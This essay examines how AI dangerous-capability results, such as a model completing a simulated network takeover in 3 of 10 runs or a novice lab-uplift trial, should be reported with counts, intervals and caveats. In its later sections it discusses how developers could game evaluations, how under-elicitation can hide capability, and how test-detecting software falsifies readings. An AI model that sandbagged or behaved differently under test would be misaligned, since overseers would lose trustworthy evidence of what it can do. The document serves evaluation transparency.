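Giving a range slightly reduces people's trust in the number and hardly affects their trust in whoever published it. A vague verbal warning reduces both more. In a preregistered experiment on migration figures with a national sample, people's prior opinions on immigration did not change this pattern.

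The researchers then tested this on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about it. The article gave the unemployment rate to some readers as 3.9%, to others as "an estimated 3.9%", and to the rest as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test internationally during the pandemic, with 10,519 people and COVID-19 figures, and again found that a range did little damage to trust.

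Calling a number "estimated" did not change how uncertain people thought it was, so the word does not work as a warning. The format of the range may matter. In one experiment, "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number, while "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not. In the next experiment, neither format lowered trust significantly.

Most of these texts gave narrower ranges than AI tests do, but the last range was nearly as wide, relative to its estimate, as the interval of 7% to 65% around Mythos Preview's 30%. Evaluators can therefore probably publish such intervals without losing much credibility.

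Readers may not learn enough from ranges, however. Van der Bles and colleagues also halved and doubled the width of a range, and people thought the number was about equally uncertain each time. They noticed the range but apparently not its width. A reader should have less confidence in a success rate from ten runs than in one from a thousand. If trust hardly falls when the interval covers most of the scale, that helps the publisher more than the reader, who may need a sentence explaining what the interval rules out.

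### From rain and medicine to attackers

These experiments used medical risks, weather, crime and public statistics, but some of the findings should also apply to AI tests. When a sentence doesn't say what a percentage is a percentage of, people fill in their own answer, whatever the subject, and a test run is a less familiar unit than a day. Americans had heard rain forecasts in percentages since 1965 and could check them against the weather every day, but a third of the New Yorkers still misread them. Hardly anyone has that much practice with success rates on a cyber range.

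A bigger difference is that attackers can retry, while the rain and drug studies measure how people understand a single chance. They don't show whether readers who see "1.7% per attempt" would realise that 41 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. It seems unlikely that many would work this out unprompted, given how few solve the needle-mark problem.

The chance that a drug causes a side effect stays much the same from year to year, so an old leaflet will not mislead a patient. An old success rate might mislead its readers, because attackers may already have replaced the model it describes with a better one. A clearer format will not fix this, and could make it worse if it makes an outdated number more memorable.

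The trust experiments apply better to some AI figures than to others. Van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about present facts, such as how many people are out of work. They distinguish it from uncertainty about the future, which people generally dislike when they have to make decisions. A count of successful runs is also a present fact. Righetti's estimate of a 0.15% annual risk of a deliberate epidemic is a forecast of an event without precedent, so the reassuring results on trust may not apply to it. Restating that estimate as "three in 2,000 years" could also mislead readers, because it sounds like a historical record but is based on a chain of judgements about motives and skills.

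Probabilities may influence people less when they dread the outcome. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which people facing an emotionally powerful outcome responded almost as strongly to a 1% chance of it as to a 99% chance. In another study, toxicologists distinguished between high and low exposure to a carcinogen, while the public tended to regard any exposure as quite risky. A deliberate epidemic is at least as frightening as cancer, so careful wording about whether novices succeed 5% or 10% of the time might make little impression on the public and mainly help specialists.

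The Mr. Jones experiment is the closest of these to a decision about releasing a model. Professionals had to decide whether to release someone who would probably do no harm but might do a great deal, based on another expert's estimate of the risk. Twice as many refused when the estimate was given as a count. The follow-up found this effect in only some of the clinicians, so it is uncertain whether a safety team or a minister would respond the same way.

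## Reporting conventions and two results rewritten

Since 2025, evaluators have had a detailed standard for presenting results, *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Eight researchers at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the policy institute GovAI wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover much more than human baselines, and most of them would also suit a cyber test.

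### What STREAM requires

Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and extra details that earn the full point. These are the ones that bear most on how a reader understands a low rate:

| Subject | Minimum | For the full point |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | How many questions or tasks the model faced | Size of the original test, and how the developer chose any subset |
| Attempts | Sampling method (such as best of five), prompts and tools | Caps on tokens or time, and other settings in detail |
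| Score | A suitable summary statistic | The reason for choosing it |
| Uncertainty | An interval or standard error | The number of full runs |
| Human baseline | People's average or similar score | Its uncertainty, and any differences from the model's test |
| Meaning of a score | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The scores that would count as such evidence, and when the developer set them |
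| Conclusion | The developer's judgement of the risk, and what it did as a result | How much each test contributed |
| Falsification | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |

Under STREAM, everything has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This is strict but right, since few readers will look it up. STREAM's criteria also include a forecast of how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. Few developers would volunteer this forecast, and it matters more when the success rate is low than when it is high.

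STREAM leaves the choice of interval to the evaluator, so a reader should ask what the interval covers. In one of its examples, a fictional model averages 47.3% over ten full runs of a test, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The limits are two standard errors either side of the average, calculated from the spread between runs. They show how much the score would vary if the model took the same test again, but not how much it would vary with different questions. For a test of 48 questions, the size in another STREAM example, an interval that allowed for the choice of questions could be nearly three times as wide.

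STREAM recommends reporting the best score as well as the average, because a single dangerous answer may matter more than typical performance. But the best score rises with the number of runs. In the fictional example, if scores followed a bell curve, the best of ten runs would typically be about 60% and the best of a hundred about 68%, with no change in the model. A maximum therefore means little without the number of runs, which STREAM requires only for the full point.

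STREAM has two gaps as a guide to reporting low success rates. It asks for limits on computing but not for what the runs cost, and it covers trials with people only in an appendix of preliminary advice. The most useful advice there is to make clear what a small trial did and did not have the statistical power to show.

### How far published reports go

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded three reports from spring 2025 against the standard, which they had helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. The reports covered fewer criteria for any single test. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23 applicable criteria and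 Google's was 5 of 19, while OpenAI's report covered 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

The gaps could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When SecureBio ran both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

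Google printed confidence intervals on that test, which the other two developers did not, but it left out human scores. Reed and colleagues added human scores for all six of Google's benchmarks and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On the virology test the experts had taken the harder format, so that comparison flatters the model.)

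None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's mind. For a low score, the missing account of elicitation is the most serious omission, because without it readers can't tell whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to elicit it.

Outside critics have made the broader charge that the results in these reports often don't support the safety claims. OpenAI judged o3 to be close to its High threshold in biology but below it. Yet o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the four biology tests in the report, and OpenAI did not explain what score would have reached the threshold. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three cyber ranges, but gave no counts. Sonnet 3.7 had already completed two of the three.

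Google provided perhaps the clearest example of why reports should state the number of attempts. It first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

The critics make a stronger case about the explanations than about the conclusions. A developer may have had good evidence that it didn't publish, and Google's cyber scores were low enough to fit its claim that the model was not dangerous. Reed and colleagues also accept that developers can have sound reasons for weighing the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. But readers can't give developers credit for unpublished reasoning. Reporting has improved in at least one respect since then. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives an indicative threshold for each of its main biology tests.

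### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that developers who follow the code comply with the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this a strong incentive.

By the time a signatory releases a model, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. In the report, the signatory must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human baselines. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold. This last requirement is close to STREAM's falsification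 criterion, which none of the three graded reports met.

The Code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. This guards against hand-picked examples but often misses rare successes. If a model succeeds in 5% of runs, five random samples have a 77% chance of all being failures. Developers must also add any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, so a regulator should still see the important successes if the developer recognises them.

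The Code requires elicitation methods that match the abilities of likely misusers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what developers report, such as scores that allow five attempts. For their most capable models, signatories must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. That interval is longer than the 4.7-month doubling time AISI estimated for cyber tasks. Signatories must update the report sooner if, for example, extra computing at the time of use has materially changed what the model can do.

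The Code lists what goes in the report without mentioning confidence intervals or the number of attempts, though a good description of a test would include both. A larger limitation for the public is that these details go to the AI Office. The Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

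California's SB 53 gives the public more direct access to less information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. A developer could probably meet this requirement by giving a success rate as a percentage, without the number of attempts.

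Late amendments softened the law. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, lighter reporting requirements for developers with revenue under $500 million, and an exemption for false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith. Companies send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and the office keeps these summaries confidential. Under these terms, the state seems unlikely to penalise anyone for reporting an accurate percentage that readers misunderstand.

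### Error bars in an official report

Government evaluators already do much of what a good convention would require. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that shows 95% intervals on its charts and explains why one is unusually wide. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, while the other models' scores came from a larger and more varied set of tasks. With this explanation, even readers who skip the statistics can understand why the score deserves less confidence.

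The text gives counts but no confidence intervals. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on 0 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the most capable models averaged 20. If the flaws were a random sample of their kind, the upper confidence bound on Kimi K3's success rate would be about 7%. The model also completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, and the confidence interval for that rate is 0.3% to 45%.

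CAISI describes Kimi K3 as performing "significantly below" the leading models on that range. Average progress supports this, at step 17 compared with 28.5. The counts of complete attacks are weaker evidence. Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts, and the leading models finished in 6 and 7. By Fisher's exact test, the difference between 1 and 7 is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference between 1 and 6 just misses the usual cutoff (p = 0.06). CAISI probably meant "significantly" in the everyday sense, but some readers will take it in the technical sense because the report includes error bars.

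The report concludes from the single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access, and then lists the range's limits. This is the right emphasis for a 10% rate, because the news was that a model due for open-weight release could complete the attack at all, three months after the first closed model did.

### A template of eight items

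The template below is a summary for the top of a system card or an institute's post, with a full STREAM report underneath. STREAM is too long to be a summary and wasn't meant as one. In the last column, "experiments" means research on how people respond to numbers, "statistics" means the item follows from the mathematics of sampling or repeated trials, and "judgement" means the item seems useful but nobody has shown that it helps readers.

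| Item | What to print | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count and denominator | "3 of 10 runs", always naming the unit | Experiments: people supply their own unit if they see only a percentage |
| Attempts allowed | Tries per task, and whether one success is enough | Statistics |
| Interval | The 95% interval, or an upper bound for zero successes | Statistics, plus experiments showing little loss of trust |
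| Cost | Total spending per success, or total spending without one | Judgement |
| Human comparison | Who the people were, how many, their time and tools, and their score | Judgement |
| Control group | Both rates and the gap in percentage points | Experiments: ratios alone persuade more |
| Date, model and conditions | Test date, model version, token budget, safeguards, defenders | Judgement |
| Main limit | One sentence on what the result does not show | Judgement, with some support from research on press releases |

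An evaluator should write "not measured" or "does not apply" where an item has no answer, because readers can't tell when a line has been left out. The evaluator should also avoid "only" and "as many as", which influence how readers feel about a number before they have read it. Both rules are based on judgement.

The template is a reasonable guess, but it is untested. A researcher could test it cheaply by randomly assigning readers to an institute's original post or a rewritten version, then asking them whether the model can carry out the attack, what a second attempt would probably achieve and whether the network had defenders.

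### The Last Ones, April 2026

The headline sentence has room for the count and one limit. For this result, the absence of defenders is the best choice because it is the biggest difference between the test and a real break-in.

> **Headline:** Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network that had no defenders in 3 of 10 attempts.

> **Summary:** AISI tested whether an AI model could take over a simulated company network without human help. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had succeeded. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. An attacker who can keep trying is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours, but has no success rate for people. The model began with access to the network, and the test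 does not show whether it could break into a company that is defending itself.

> **Technical line**
> In results published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a test on one network, in 3 of 10 runs (30%, exact 95% interval 7% to 65%). It completed 22 steps on average. Each run was a single attempt with up to 100 million tokens, so the ten runs together used at most 333 million tokens per complete attack. The model was given initial access and faced no active defenders or penalty for alerts. The test would take a human an estimated 20 hours, but the human success rate was not measured. A control group does not apply.

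The compute used is given in tokens because the limit on each run lets us work out a maximum. Ten runs of at most 100 million tokens each produced three successes. A dollar figure would help more people, but calculating it would require knowing what AISI actually spent.

The line should identify the model more exactly. A build date would distinguish the version AISI tested from the stronger one Anthropic's partners already had.

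The summary leaves out the estimated 71% chance of at least one success in three attempts because that figure would look far more exact than it is. Most readers only need to know that repeated attempts help, and analysts can calculate the estimate from the technical line.

### The laboratory trial

A summary of Active Site's trial needs a different emphasis, because the trial had a control group and its main result was inconclusive. The summary should keep readers from wrongly concluding that "AI doesn't help" or that "69% succeeded".

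> **Headline:** Four of 77 beginners with AI models and 5 of 76 without them finished a set of laboratory tasks, too few to show whether the models helped.

> **Summary:** In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried three tasks that stand in for making a virus. All had the internet, and 77 also had leading AI models. After eight weeks, 4 of those 77 (5.2%) and 5 of the other 76 (6.6%) had finished all three tasks. Giving models to 100 similar people could plausibly change the number who finish by anything from 10 fewer to 7 more. A very large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The trial does not show how much newer models would help, or how a more skilled or determined person would do.

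> **Technical line**
> In a randomised trial, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt three core tasks, with repeated attempts allowed. The trial used mid-2025 models without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Of the 77 novices with model access, 4 succeeded, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, a difference of −1.4 points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9) and a risk ratio of 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62). The trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. It supplied the laboratory and materials and did not measure the cost to an attacker.

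The control group is the human comparison here, so a separate expert baseline would add little. The cost item should exclude the trial's reported cost of $1.9 million, because that is what researchers paid to study 153 people. Dividing it by the four successes would give a large figure that doesn't measure what a success costs.

The higher success rate in cell culture belongs in the body of the report, with both groups' rates side by side, though some readers will object that the headline then hides the most promising finding. Switching the headline from the outcome registered in advance to whichever task looked most interesting would undo much of the value of registering that outcome.

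### Objections to the template

Cost figures are the reported item most likely to help an attacker, because criminals can use them to see which attacks are worth automating. For most cyber tests there is still a good case for publishing them, since criminals can find the cost themselves by making a few attempts, while a hospital deciding how much protection to buy can hardly do the same. Irregular's cryptographic challenge cost about $224 per success, so withholding that figure would delay a serious criminal by perhaps an afternoon. The cost of attacking a fictional network also reveals little about any particular real one.

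The reply fails for biology, where each attempt may take months and scarce materials, so a published comparison of routes could save an attacker a lot of work. It also fails for unpublished cyber techniques. In both cases the evaluator should give the figure to a government institute and print "withheld" in the cost line, even though readers lose information that no wording can replace.

People may also skip the caveats. The layers are meant to help, since someone who reads only one sentence still gets the count and the most important limit. Reporters may still drop the limit, since only a fifth of health stories carried over a caveat from the press release, and nothing in the template stops an editor from cutting it. Choosing one limit also makes the others less prominent, and a publisher could choose the one that suits it best. For the April result, a company selling security software might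 prefer "in a test limited to 100 million tokens", which is true and makes the model sound more dangerous.

Developers can game standard formats in other ways. A developer could compare its model with an unusually strong group of experts, run many tests and put only the most favourable result in the box, or do so few runs that the interval is too wide to rule anything out. The best defence is to fix the main outcome, the number of runs and the comparison group before testing, and to file them with an outside body. STREAM gives credit for registering in advance how the developer will interpret the results, and the EU Code makes selective reporting to the regulator harder by requiring all relevant results.

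Neither measure catches a developer that tests badly on purpose or makes little effort. *STREAM (ChemBio)* grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn every point for a deeply flawed evaluation if it described the flaws. One of the paper's warnings from other industries is Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests. The cars' software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted, so a better reporting form would still have recorded false readings. Only independent testing can deal with this, and outside evaluators often get limited access and little time. The Code offers some protection to independent researchers who test a model after release. A signatory can't take legal action against researchers over their findings if they follow its disclosure policy, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

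Finally, some details have to stay confidential. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods for others to audit them, without publishing instructions for misuse or exposing their intellectual property. STREAM allows a developer to withhold a sensitive detail if the developer shares it with an independent party, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that party. This works well for dangerous questions and protocols. Most of the template is harmless to publish, because a count of successes is seldom useful to an attacker.

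Elicitation is especially hard to report openly. The prompts and tools that draw out a model's full ability may be dangerous, commercially valuable or both, so developers have good reasons to keep them private. An institute can confirm that the effort was serious, but readers then have to trust the institute's judgement instead of the developer's. That is usually an improvement, though the public still cannot check the elicitation, which a low success rate depends on most.
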